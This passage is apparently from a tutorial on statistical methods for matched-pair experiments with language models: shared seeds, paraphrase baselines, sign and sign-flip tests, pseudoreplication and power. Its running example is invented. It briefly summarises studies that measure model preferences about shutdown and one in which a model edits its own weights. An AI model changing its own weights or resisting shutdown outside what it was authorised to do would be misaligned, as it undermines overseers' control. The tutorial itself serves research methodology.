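The question order can come from the pair's seed, so that both sessions get the same order and anyone can reproduce it. The draw for the order needs its own label, such as "pair 7, question order", for the same reason each answer does. Suppose the software used one draw, *u*, to choose both the order and the last answer, putting the rating first whenever *u* was below 0.50. Pairs are discordant when *u* is between 0.30 and 0.50, so every discordant pair would have the rating first. The effect would appear to be 40 points when the rating came first and zero otherwise, even if the order made no difference.

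Drawing the question order separately for each of 12 pairs produces an even split only 23% of the time. To guarantee an even split, the experimenter can write a list with six entries for each order and shuffle it with a single seed.

Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 participants for each model and condition, numbered them 0 to 29, and used each number as a seed. The seed determined the participant's stimuli, how gains and losses alternated, and which option came first in a separate set of choices between a gamble and a sure amount. Participant 7 therefore saw the same material whichever model was used. The gamble was option A in 45 of the 90 choices in the longest version.

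These seeds fixed what the model read but not the random sampling of its answers. The researchers warn that rerunning the experiment may not produce the same answers, partly because the service they used may send requests to different versions of a model. Experimenters who report seeds should say whether the seeds control the stimuli or the sampling.

The options within a question also have an order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that moving an option within a menu can change the value a model attaches to it. In the invented question, the option to do another task always comes before the option to stop, and the experimenter could reverse that order in half the pairs too.

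### What a message changes besides the verdict

The messages in the invented experiment differ in one word, but that word conveys more than the verdict. "Rejected" sounds harsher than "accepted", and it suggests that the summary was poor, that the user is hard to please and perhaps that corrections will follow. Real messages also differ in length, since people usually explain a rejection and often accept work without comment. A matched pair measures the effect of the whole message and cannot show how much each of these differences contributes.

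*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) makes the same point about a package of changes to a harness, or agent scaffold. In the comparison sessions, the harness showed the model the full history of its work and stopped when the history no longer fitted. In the treated sessions, it shortened old tool results, intervened when the model repeated itself and prevented some predictable errors with commands. On 169 programming tasks with little room for the history, a Qwen model solved 43 in the comparison sessions and 72 in the treated ones. It solved 34 only with the changes and 5 only without them.

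Lewis states that the pairing estimates the total effect of the package, not the effect of any one rule. Comparison sessions ended early when they ran out of room, so the treated sessions took about twice as many steps, and the total effect includes this extra work. Lewis proposes a follow-up that would keep the other changes and switch only the interventions on or off. The total effect also depended on the setting. When there was enough room for the whole history, the model solved 102 of the same tasks in the comparison sessions and 101 in the treated ones.

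Changing only one thing is harder in a message than in software, because the model may infer things that no one wrote. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a grocery customer and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal price. They meant to change only the price, but when they asked the model to fill in other details, at higher prices it also gave a higher price at the last purchase, more expensive rival products and more days until the expiry date. In a survey of about 1,000 people, fewer chose to buy as the price rose, whereas the simulated customers bought most often at mid-range prices.

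Stating the missing facts made the simulated customers much more rigid than real shoppers. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included the price of a rival product, they bought the Coke only if it cost no more than the rival. Gui and Toubia had more success when they told the model that the price had been drawn at random. Across several GPT models, this reduced the error in predicting people's purchases by between 1% and more than 60%.

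The experimenter could likewise tell the model that the reviewer's verdict was random. The model would then have no reason to infer that its summary was poor, but the experiment would measure its response to a verdict it had been told was random. Gui and Toubia wanted to simulate people, so an inferred rival price was an error. In the invented experiment, the inference that the summary was poor may be the main reason a rejection makes the model more likely to ask to stop. That inference is part of the effect if the claim is "Telling the model its work was rejected makes it more likely to ask to stop", but it has to be excluded if the claim is "Rejection makes the model more likely to ask to stop even when it believes its work was good".

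An experimenter can find out what the model infers from each message by asking it questions in separate branches. The experimenter could ask how good the summary was in one branch, how strict the reviewer is in another, and how much work remains in a third. If the model expects an hour of corrections after a rejection, it may be asking in order to avoid them.

### Paraphrase baselines

Any change to a prompt can change the answer, so a difference after a rejection may have little to do with the rejection. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 cases changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of them. Merely rephrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the 14.9% is not on its own evidence of gender bias.

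In causal inference terms, the edit is a compound treatment because it changes both the patient's gender and the particular words used. Gender has a single well-defined effect only if every way of expressing it has the same effect, an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance.

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because paraphrasing more of the text changes more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of a small Llama model's answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

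They applied this baseline to an earlier study that reported medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five concerned colourful language on the smaller of two models, and none concerned gender. Repeat pairs alone would not have shown this, because 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repeated runs of an unaltered prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

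Some biases remain after comparison with the baseline. In another task, the researchers gave two Qwen models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40%. This shift was seldom enough to change the larger model's answer, so gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. The bias became clear when the researchers measured the direction and size of the change in the model's probabilities.

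In the medical results, a count of changed answers can hide a consistent shift, as it could with the Werewolf votes. Yang and colleagues also found no gender effect using measures based on the probabilities, but the data set had only 100 cases. They add that some paraphrases may change the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too strict. A result that does not exceed the baseline therefore does not prove that gender has no effect.

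For the invented experiment, a suitable paraphrase changes one word of the acceptance message but keeps the verdict, for example "The assessor accepted your summary". The experimenter can run it against the original message with the same seeds and calculate the average effect as usual. If replacing "reviewer" with "assessor" raised stopping by 3 points and a rejection raised it by 20, the verdict would probably explain most of the increase after a rejection, but not if both changes raised it by 20 points. It is better to test several paraphrases, because any one may be unusual.

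Paraphrases of the message also affect how much evidence the pairs provide. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models play shoppers who read a statement that a customer wanted to buy sneakers. They wrote 50 versions of the statement and split them into two groups. Both groups described the same product, so there was no preference to find, yet in some set-ups standard paired tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% detected one more than 80% of the time. The tests treated the shoppers as independent, but a phrase that made one shopper more interested tended to do the same to the others.

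The same thing can happen if all 12 pairs use the sentence "The reviewer rejected your summary". Any peculiarity of that sentence affects every pair, so running more pairs with it does not reduce the effect. Helm and Priebe solve this by calculating one average difference for each wording and testing those averages. They also found that, for the same number of requests, using more wordings with fewer repeats usually made a real effect easier to detect.

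### Different ways of measuring a preference

Paraphrasing a question leaves it much the same, but an experimenter could also measure a wish to stop in different ways, such as asking how many points the model would give up to avoid another task.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested whether such methods agree. Hung presented eight models with 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, repetitive work and being able to leave a distressing conversation. Five types of prompt, which Hung calls instruments, measured each model's preference regarding each outcome. One asked the model to choose between two outcomes, and another asked it to predict that choice. Two offered points with a rising penalty, stated in numbers in one and in words in the other, and recorded when the model stopped collecting them. The last asked how much of one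 outcome was worth how much of another. Hung ran every combination five times.

Each model ranks the outcomes, and part of that ranking is specific to the model. Of that model-specific variation, 87.6% changed with the instrument and 12.4% stayed the same. Noise alone makes instruments disagree, so Hung ran the same calculation on 200 simulated data sets in which the instrument had no effect. The share that changed averaged 28% across the simulations and was below 37% in 95% of them.

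Instruments of the same type gave similar results, but the two types did not agree. Choices correlated with predicted choices at 0.99, and the two points-based methods correlated with each other at 0.86, but choices correlated with the points-based methods at 0.01 and −0.29. Hung estimates that doubling the repeats would raise the reliability of a model's ranking only from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. A reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

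The correlations between instruments use all eight models, but the 87.6% and the reliability estimates use only five, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too many answers that could not be scored. Hung had to write part of the wording for the verbal points-based method, and says an error there could explain the negative correlation. Some disagreement between instruments may also be legitimate, because choosing between two outcomes and giving something up to avoid one are different decisions.

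Hung compared preferences rather than the effect of an event on them, so the 87.6% does not apply directly to matched pairs. A model could prefer stopping on one instrument and continuing on another, and still move towards stopping on both after a rejection. But this needs testing. The outcome closest to the wish to stop, leaving a distressing conversation, was one of four out of 15 on which the instruments showed no stable difference between models. The experimenter could add a behavioural measure to the direct question, such as the word that let models switch conversations in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*. If a rejection increases stopping on both measures, the result is less likely to depend on one question.

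### Two orders, three wordings and a neutral message

A broader version of the invented experiment uses three wordings of the message, each with a neutral form:

| Wording | Acceptance | Rejection | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer accepted your summary | The reviewer rejected your summary | The reviewer received your summary |
| 2 | The reviewer will use your summary | The reviewer will not use your summary | The reviewer will read your summary |
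| 3 | Your summary passed review | Your summary failed review | Your summary is in review |

Each matched pair gains a third session with the neutral message. All three sessions start from the same saved summary and use the same seeds, wording and question order. The question about what the model's task was always comes first. The session rating and the question about stopping follow, in either order.

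The neutral session shows how much each message contributes to a difference. If the model asks to stop in 50% of sessions after a rejection, 42% after a neutral message and 30% after an acceptance, then rejection raises the rate by 8 percentage points and acceptance lowers it by 12. Without the neutral message, the experimenter might attribute all 20 points to the rejection. A neutral message can still affect the model, however. A model that reads "Your summary is in review" may expect more work when the review is over.

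Three wordings and two question orders make six combinations. Twelve sets of three sessions, 36 sessions in all, allow two sets for each combination. This is enough to average the effect over the combinations, but not to compare them. Even if the shared seeds work perfectly, the difference between the effects in the two orders has a standard error of about 23 points.

Three wordings are also too few for Helm and Priebe's test, which calculates how often a result as large would occur if the sign of each wording's average were random. Three wordings allow only eight patterns of signs. Even when all three averages have the same sign, two of the eight patterns are at least as extreme, so the *p*-value can never be lower than 0.25. With six wordings, the minimum is 0.03. An experimenter with three wordings can draw conclusions about those three, but has little basis for a claim about other ways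 of announcing a rejection.

A much larger experiment could estimate the effect for every combination. Its results might look like this:

| Wording | Rating before stopping question | Stopping question before rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected | 30 points | 14 points |
| Will or will not use | 28 points | 12 points |
| Passed or failed | 26 points | 10 points |

In these invented results, the wording hardly matters, but the effect is 28 points when the model has just rated the session and 12 points when it hasn't. The experimenter should report both figures, because the overall average of 20 points describes neither order well. The 12-point figure is the better estimate of the effect when nobody asks the model to rate a session first.

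## Estimating and testing the effect over many pairs

Suppose the experimenter returns to the original two messages and runs 12 matched pairs, each with its own source text and seed. The model asks to stop in 8 of the 12 sessions with a rejection and in 3 of the 12 with an acceptance. The pairs divide as follows:

| | Stops after acceptance | Continues after acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
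| Stops after rejection | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Continues after rejection | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Seven pairs are discordant. In six of them the model stops only after the rejection, and in one it stops only after the acceptance.

### The estimate and its standard error

For pair *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the response in the treated session minus the response in the comparison session. Six pairs have a difference of 1, one has −1 and five have 0. The mean of these differences estimates the average effect:

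*d̄* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)/*n* = (6 − 1)/12 = 0.42

Rejection therefore appears to raise stopping by 42 percentage points, which is also the gap between 8/12 and 3/12. The standard error depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair:

standard error = √[ Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ]

Six of the differences lie 0.58 from the mean, one lies 1.42 away and five lie 0.42 away. Their squares add up to 4.92. Dividing by 12 × 11 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.19, or 19 points. The formula uses *n* − 1 because the differences lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true effect, so dividing by *n* × *n* would make the standard error too small.

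The formula already includes any gain in precision from the shared seeds, so the experimenter doesn't have to adjust it.

### Whether the shared seed helped

In these data, the model stops in two thirds of the treated sessions and a quarter of the comparison sessions. If the two sessions in a pair were unrelated, the model would be expected to stop in both in 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of pairs, or 2 of the 12, which is exactly the number in the table. The covariance is therefore zero, and the formula for 24 independent sessions also gives a standard error of 19 points, so sharing a seed did not make the estimate more precise.

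Suppose that the totals are still 8 and 3, but only five pairs are discordant, and in all five the model stops only in the session with the rejection. The model then stops in both sessions in three pairs and in neither session in four. The estimate is still 42 points, but the standard error falls to 15 points. With unrelated sessions, the experimenter would need about 20 pairs for the same precision.

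Twelve pairs are too few to measure the covariance well. Even if the two sessions in each pair were unrelated, there would be about a 25% chance that all three pairs that stopped after an acceptance also stopped after a rejection. The second set of results is therefore weak evidence that the seed worked, and the first is weak evidence that it failed. Repeat pairs test the seed more directly.

### The exact sign test

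The experimenter also wants to know how likely such a result would be if rejection had no effect. As before, let *p* be the probability of stopping after a rejection, *q* the probability of stopping after an acceptance, and *j* the probability that both sessions stop. The model stops only after the rejection with probability *p* − *j*, and only after the acceptance with probability *q* − *j*. If *p* equals *q*, these two probabilities are equal whatever the coupling, so in a discordant pair the session that stops is equally likely to be the one with the rejection or the one with the acceptance.

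The exact sign test calculates how often seven fair coins would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 1. Seven coins can land in 128 equally likely ways. Eight of these give six or seven heads, and another eight give six or seven tails, so the *p*-value is 16/128 = 0.125. If rejection had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in one experiment in eight. The result isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a *p*-value below 0.05.

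For yes/no responses, this is the exact form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Another form squares the difference between the two kinds of discordant pair, divides by their sum and looks up the result in a chi-square distribution. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests language-model agents on the design of scientific instruments, uses the exact form throughout because the chi-square approximation is unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. The invented data show how much this can matter:

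| | Discordant pairs in both directions | All discordant pairs in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only after rejection | 6 | 5 |
| Stops only after acceptance | 1 | 0 |
| Estimated effect | 42 points | 42 points |
| Standard error | 19 points | 15 points |
| Exact *p*-value | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Chi-square *p*-value | 0.059 | 0.025 |

The second result is significant under the approximation but not under the exact test. Likewise, in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), five comparisons of human and automated judges looked significant under a method for unpaired data but were not significant under the exact test. The common rule of thumb of adding and subtracting two standard errors also gives too narrow a range with so few pairs. For the first set of results, that range is about 3 to 80 points, which wrongly suggests that the data rule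 out zero.

The sign test leaves out ties, which for yes/no responses are the pairs whose two sessions agree, but ties do affect the size of the estimate. If 6 pairs differ in one direction and 1 in the other, the estimated effect is 42 percentage points among 12 pairs but only 0.4 among 1,200, while the *p*-value is 0.125 in both cases. The experimenter should therefore report the number of ties and both discordant counts. *NeutronGym* reports discordant counts so that readers can see how few episodes may account for a difference.

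Some researchers use a one-sided test, which counts only splits in the expected direction. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether small models can learn to repair their own code, specified a one-sided McNemar test before data collection. A one-sided test would halve the *p*-value for the 6-to-1 split to 0.0625, but such a test is fair only if the experimenter decided beforehand to treat any result in the other direction as no effect. A two-sided test suits the invented experiment better because a rejected model might well choose another task to make up for the failure.

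A real model can produce seven discordant pairs with no treatment. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice under the same prompt. It rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on 7 items. Four changes went one way and three the other, which gives an exact *p*-value of 1.

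### The sign-flip permutation test

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, which discards information when the response is a rating but not when it is yes or no. The sign-flip permutation test also uses the size of each difference.

Suppose the model rates each session from 1 to 10, and the experimenter subtracts the rating after an acceptance from the rating after a rejection. Four of the 12 pairs are ties. The other differences are −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, +1 and +1, and the mean over all 12 pairs is −1.1. If the message had no effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore goes through all 256 ways of assigning signs to the eight nonzero differences and counts those that give a mean at least as far from zero as the real one. There are 18, so the *p*-value is 0.07. The sign test uses only the counts of six falls and two rises,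 and its *p*-value is 0.29.

Ties stay in the sign-flip test as zeros. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so ties do not affect the *p*-value, although they pull the mean difference towards zero. With yes/no responses, every nonzero difference is 1 or −1, and the sign-flip test gives the same result as the sign test.

The number of sign patterns doubles with each nonzero difference, so researchers with many pairs usually try a random sample of patterns. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, tested whether grammatical mistakes in a prompt made models' answers more biased. For each benchmark item, they compared the clean prompt with the version containing mistakes. They then swapped the two versions of each item with probability one half, which reverses the sign of the item's difference, and recalculated the mean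 difference. They repeated this 10,000 times. Their *p*-value is (*c* + 1)/10,001, where *c* is the number of repetitions with a mean difference at least as large as the real one. Adding 1 to both counts includes the real arrangement and prevents a *p*-value of zero.

Both tests need more than equal average ratings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compared training runs that started from the same seed, gives the conditions for the sign-flip test. Either the two members of a pair must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels gives an equally likely result, or the differences must be independent and symmetric about zero. The sign test needs less symmetry, but rises and falls must be equally likely.

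An earlier example breaks both conditions. The message had no effect on the ratings, but the coupling made the rating fall by one point in two thirds of pairs and rise by two points in the other third. With six pairs, both tests give a *p*-value of 0.03 whenever all six ratings move in the same direction. That should happen in 3% of experiments, but with this coupling it happens in 9%. The sign test gets worse with more pairs. With 60 pairs, about 40 ratings would fall and 20 would rise, giving a *p*-value of about 0.01 although the average effect is zero. The sign-flip test becomes more reliable with more pairs because it uses the mean.

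### Several answers from one session

The coin-toss calculation is also valid only if the pairs' results are independent of one another. Suppose the experimenter asks three differently worded questions about stopping in every session, and the model's three answers within a session always agree. Counting each answer separately turns 12 comparisons into 36 and the split of 6 to 1 into 18 to 3. The *p*-value falls from 0.125 to 0.0015 and the standard error from 19 points to 11, although the two extra questions added no information.

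*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering students, calls this mistake pseudoreplication. It advises researchers to find the level at which they rerun the experiment independently, such as the seed in a simulation, and to summarise each independent run with one number. In the invented experiment, that number could be the share of the three answers in which the model asks to stop, and the 12 pairs would then give 12 differences.

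When answers agree only partly, the extra ones are worth something. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish used for interviews with people from the same neighbourhood. If *m* measurements have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent ones. Three answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5. The correlation can be much higher in practice. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), repeated direct estimates by a Qwen model with 8 billion weights had a correlation of 0.97 within an item, so two repeats were worth only 1.02 independent ones. For matched pairs, ρ is the correlation between the within-pair differences. The answers themselves may be strongly correlated while the differences are not.

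### Several seeds in one scenario

It is less obvious that pairs with different seeds can also depend on one another. Suppose rejection raises stopping by 40 points with half of all source texts and has no effect with the other half, so the average effect is 20 points. Suppose also that the shared seeds work perfectly. The standard error of the estimated average over all texts then depends on how the experimenter spreads the pairs:

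| Source texts | Seeds per text | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 points |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 15 points |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 22 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 points |

With a single text, extra seeds only make the estimate of that text's effect more precise. The estimate approaches either 0 or 40 points, depending on the text, and remains 20 points away from the average across texts. The usual formula for the standard error does not account for this difference, and would give 1.5 points for 1,000 pairs from a text with the larger effect.

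The right unit therefore depends on the claim. Twelve seeds give 12 independent pairs if the claim is about how rejection affects the model after one particular text. For a claim about texts in general, the experimenter should average the differences within each text and treat each average as one observation. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) does this with 40 tasks and three seeds, which gives 40 paired observations per benchmark instead of 120. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) computes its uncertainty ranges by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios, because several questions about one scenario share the same starting state.

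Researchers do not always make such corrections. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reports 160 outputs per condition, from eight task templates run 20 times each. The paper acknowledges that these are not independent tasks and that its confidence intervals ignore the grouping.

### From 60 trials to 15 blocks

*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can change a *p*-value. Sweeney studied how to make a model forget private facts without losing the refusals it later learned about them. He compared a weight edit with two adjustable settings to a simpler edit with one. The two-setting edit kept more of the refusals in all 60 trials across three models.

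If all 60 trials were independent, the one-sided *p*-value would be 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. But each model had five data seeds and four trials per seed, and trials with the same data seed could depend on one another. Sweeney therefore averaged each group of four trials into a block. All 15 block averages were positive, giving a one-sided *p*-value of 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. This calculation allows any dependence within a block, because each block counts as one observation even if its four trials are identical.

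It still assumes that the 15 blocks are independent. If the three models shared the same five data sets, and an easy data set favoured the new method in every model, the most cautious count would be five blocks, with a *p*-value of 0.03. Sweeney also ran 70 new trials on new data seeds, including some on a fourth model. All 70 were positive, as were all 20 block averages, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of the original data sets.

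Conversations between agents produce many more measurements per independent run. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) simulated a social network in which 12 agents wrote posts and voted on each other's for six rounds. Their main experiment produced 35,616 posts. An agent that reads its neighbours' posts may repeat their words, so the posts within a simulation are not independent.

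Usman and Williamson instead used blocks, each consisting of one model, one topic and one seed run under all four conditions. They had 64 blocks from four small models and 48 from three larger ones, and analysed the two groups separately. For each comparison, they calculated one difference per block and applied an exact sign test and a sign-flip test to the differences. For the sign-flip test, they tried every sign pattern when at most 20 differences were nonzero and a million random patterns otherwise.

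Showing agents a feed of popular posts made their final posts slightly more similar in vocabulary than showing them only the topic. On a scale where 1 means the same mix of words, similarity rose by 0.008 in the first group and 0.011 in the second, with sign-flip *p*-values of about 0.0001 and 0.000001. Spreading a persuasive argument across four accounts instead of one did not reliably change the agents' opinions. The estimates for the two groups had opposite signs, with *p*-values of 0.11 and 0.33.

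These blocks are not fully independent either. The 112 blocks come from only seven models, four topics and four seeds, so many share a model or topic. If something about one model made its agents imitate one another, it would affect all 16 of that model's blocks. Usman and Williamson acknowledge that their tests do not support conclusions about other models or topics.

### A test on 490 problems

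Matched pairs can also test a change to a model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model access to its own weights and asked it to improve its mathematics without training. The model wrote small programs to alter the weights, tested the results and submitted an edit. The researchers then had the original and edited models each answer every one of 490 new problems eight times, using the same seeds for both models.

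The edited model answered 58.3% correctly and the original 57.2%. For each problem, Fan and his co-authors subtracted the original model's share of correct answers from the edited model's, and they applied a one-sided sign-flip test to the 490 differences. They did not treat the 3,920 pairs of answers as independent, because the eight answers to a problem may be correlated. They had chosen the problems, the test and the threshold in advance. The *p*-value was 0.038, or about 0.08 in a two-sided test, so the evidence for this edit is modest. Two of the model's later edits, tested in the same way, raised accuracy by 4.0 and 6.6 points, with *p*-values below 0.00001.

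The first result implies a standard error of about 0.6 points. It would have been about 1.1 points if each of the 3,920 answers from each model had come from a different problem with its own seed. Pairing therefore nearly halved the standard error, but the published figures do not show how much of the reduction came from the shared problems and how much from the shared seeds. The problems probably contributed more, because they vary in difficulty and because the shared seeds did not keep long answers similar.

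Reruns with the same weights and seeds began alike and then diverged, so some results differed even when the researchers compared the original model with itself. They conclude that a single pair of answers cannot show what an edit caused.

Their paper explains why the sign test, which they used when each problem had only one answer, can tolerate this. If an edit has no effect, a pair that changes is as likely to change in one direction as in the other. Diverging runs create more of these discordant pairs without favouring either model, and a real effect still shows up as an uneven split between the two directions.

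The extra discordant pairs make an effect harder to detect. In the one-token example, if the shared seed works perfectly, the discordant pairs among 100 pairs typically split 20 to 0, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.000002. If the sessions share no randomness, they typically split 35 to 15, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.007.

### Errors that the tests miss

Noise is harmless to the sign test only if it affects both sides of the comparison equally. If a provider updates the model after the experimenter has run all the acceptances but before the rejections, any resulting change in behaviour will show up in the tests as an effect of the message. This is another reason to run the two sessions of each pair side by side.

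Discarding sessions can cause a similar error. Suppose the experimenter ran 14 pairs and dropped two because the model answered vaguely after the rejection. If both vague answers meant "continue", and the model asked to stop after the acceptance in both pairs, the split should have been 6 to 3 instead of 6 to 1, with a *p*-value of 0.51. When Usman and Williamson's software could not read an agent's answer, it kept the agent's previous opinion and left the agent in the data. They reported that this happened in less than 0.3% of posts. An experimenter should write down a rule for unclear answers before seeing any of them.

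A small *p*-value also doesn't show which part of a treatment mattered. Usman and Williamson showed agents a feed of other posts ranked by popularity, and they suggest adding an unranked feed to separate the effect of seeing the posts from the effect of ranking them.

Fan and his co-authors' test on 490 problems shows whether one particular edit helped, but not how often a model that edits itself will find a useful edit. Estimating that rate means counting each editing session as one observation. The researchers report eight sessions under their second procedure, five of which ended with the model withdrawing its edit. *CircuitLens* (2026), which compares ways of choosing training data, makes the same distinction. It says that a McNemar test over benchmark questions applies to a single pair of training runs, and it analyses the variation between training seeds separately.

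Experimenters who test several models may also misread a significant effect in one and a non-significant effect in another as evidence that the models differ. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tests the difference directly. With agents based on GPT-4o mini, 84 episodes recovered only with the treatment and 29 only without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the counts were 46 and 49. The paper compares the logarithms of the two ratios, 2.9 and 0.94. They differ by 3.8 times the standard error of that difference, so the treatment probably affected the two sets of agents differently. This calculation again treats every episode as independent, and the paper leaves correcting for shared task templates to future work.

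## What a small number of pairs can and cannot show

The 12 invented pairs gave a split of 6 to 1 and a *p*-value of 0.125. Rejection may have little effect on this model, or 12 pairs may be too few to reveal its effect. An experimenter can calculate before the first session how large an effect must be for a given number of pairs to detect it. A dozen pairs can usually detect only large effects.

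### The smallest possible *p*-value

If all *n* discordant pairs in an experiment point the same way, the sign test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 2/2ⁿ, and no other split gives a smaller one:

| Discordant pairs, all in one direction | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |

An experiment with five discordant pairs can't reach 0.05, however strong the effect is and however many other pairs agree.

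*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes a comparison that could not have reached significance because the model made too few initial errors. Sethi tested software that checks a model's answer and replaces it if the check suggests a mistake. The model's first answer was wrong on only four of 60 school arithmetic problems, so software that replaced only wrong answers could improve at most four results. Even if it corrected all four, the *p*-value would be 0.125. Sethi recommends counting the initial errors first and comparing that number with the six discordant pairs that the test needs.

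The invented experiment would have the same problem if the model already asked to stop in most sessions with an acceptance. If it did so in 56 of 60, rejection could add a request to stop in only four pairs. The experimenter could check for this with a few trial sessions with an acceptance before running the rest.

### Several questions at once

An experimenter who asks several questions needs more discordant pairs for each. With five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five needs a p-value of 0.01 or lower. Seven discordant pairs can't produce one even if they all differ in the same direction, so each question needs at least eight.

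Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, train an agent by returning to a saved decision point, running both the action it chose and an alternative, and comparing the final scores. To see whether this helped, they trained models with their method and with rival methods, using the same eight training seeds for each. Each test therefore had eight differences, one per seed, and the smallest p-value the sign-flip test could give was 2/256, or 0.0078.

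Meng and colleagues planned six comparisons, and in four of them all eight seeds favoured the new method. Those four therefore had the same *p*-value, although their average gains ranged from 3.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Meng and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, without letting an adjusted value fall below an earlier one. This gave 6 × 0.0078 = 0.047 for all four. If they had planned a seventh comparison, the smallest possible adjusted value would have been 0.055, and none of their results could have been significant.

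Correcting for multiple comparisons makes differences harder to detect in larger samples too. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, calculates that a single test on 100 paired observations could detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in four experiments out of five. After a Holm correction for all 666 comparisons among 37 models, the difference would have to be 0.48 standard deviations. An experimenter can avoid most of this loss of sensitivity by naming one main question in advance, such as whether the model wants to stop, and treating the others as exploratory.

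### Power

The power of an experiment is the probability that it gives a significant result when the treatment has a real effect of a stated size. Researchers often aim for 80%.

Suppose that 80% of discordant pairs show more stopping after a rejection and 20% show less. With 10 discordant pairs, the sign test needs a split of at least 9 to 1 to reach significance, which occurs 38% of the time. With 20, it needs at least 15 to 5, which occurs 80% of the time. If 30% of all pairs are discordant, the experimenter must run about 67 pairs, or 134 sessions, to get 20 discordant ones.

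For larger experiments, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximation for the smallest effect that has 80% power:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(share of discordant pairs / number of pairs)

With 67 pairs and a 30% share, the formula gives 19 points, close to the 18 points in the example. It also shows why the size of a gain is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In the paper's data, a gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from the same number of items, because fewer answers changed in the comparison with the smaller gain.

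In the one-token version of the invented experiment, the model asks to stop with probability 0.50 after a rejection and 0.30 after an acceptance. Adding up the probabilities of all the results that would be significant gives the power of the sign test:

| Pairs | Power, shared draw | Power, separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 6% |
| 20 | 20% | 15% |
| 60 | 99% | 52% |

With 12 pairs, power is very poor whether the draws are shared or separate. Sharing the draw makes the estimate more precise but lowers the power, because the test needs six discordant pairs and a shared draw produces only 2.4 on average. Separate draws produce six on average, though many of them are due to luck.

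With 60 pairs, the shared draw has the advantage instead. It produces about 12 discordant pairs, all in the same direction, which is far more than significance requires. Separate draws produce about 30, which typically split 21 to 9 and only just reach significance. Detecting the effect with 80% probability takes 39 pairs with a shared draw and more than 100 with separate draws.

The sign test loses power in small experiments because it excludes the pairs that agree. It also does not depend on any assumption about how well the seed works, so, unlike in the argument about pair 7, one discordant pair is not enough to show that the message changed an answer.

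### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

With 12 pairs, a result can be significant only if at least six more pairs differ in one direction than in the other, an observed difference of at least 50 points. The true effect in the example is 20 points, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.5 times that. The average significant estimate is 52 points with a shared draw and 57 with separate draws.

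In 2014, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called an exaggerated estimate a type M error, for magnitude, and a significant result in the wrong direction a type S error, for sign. Both become more common as power falls.

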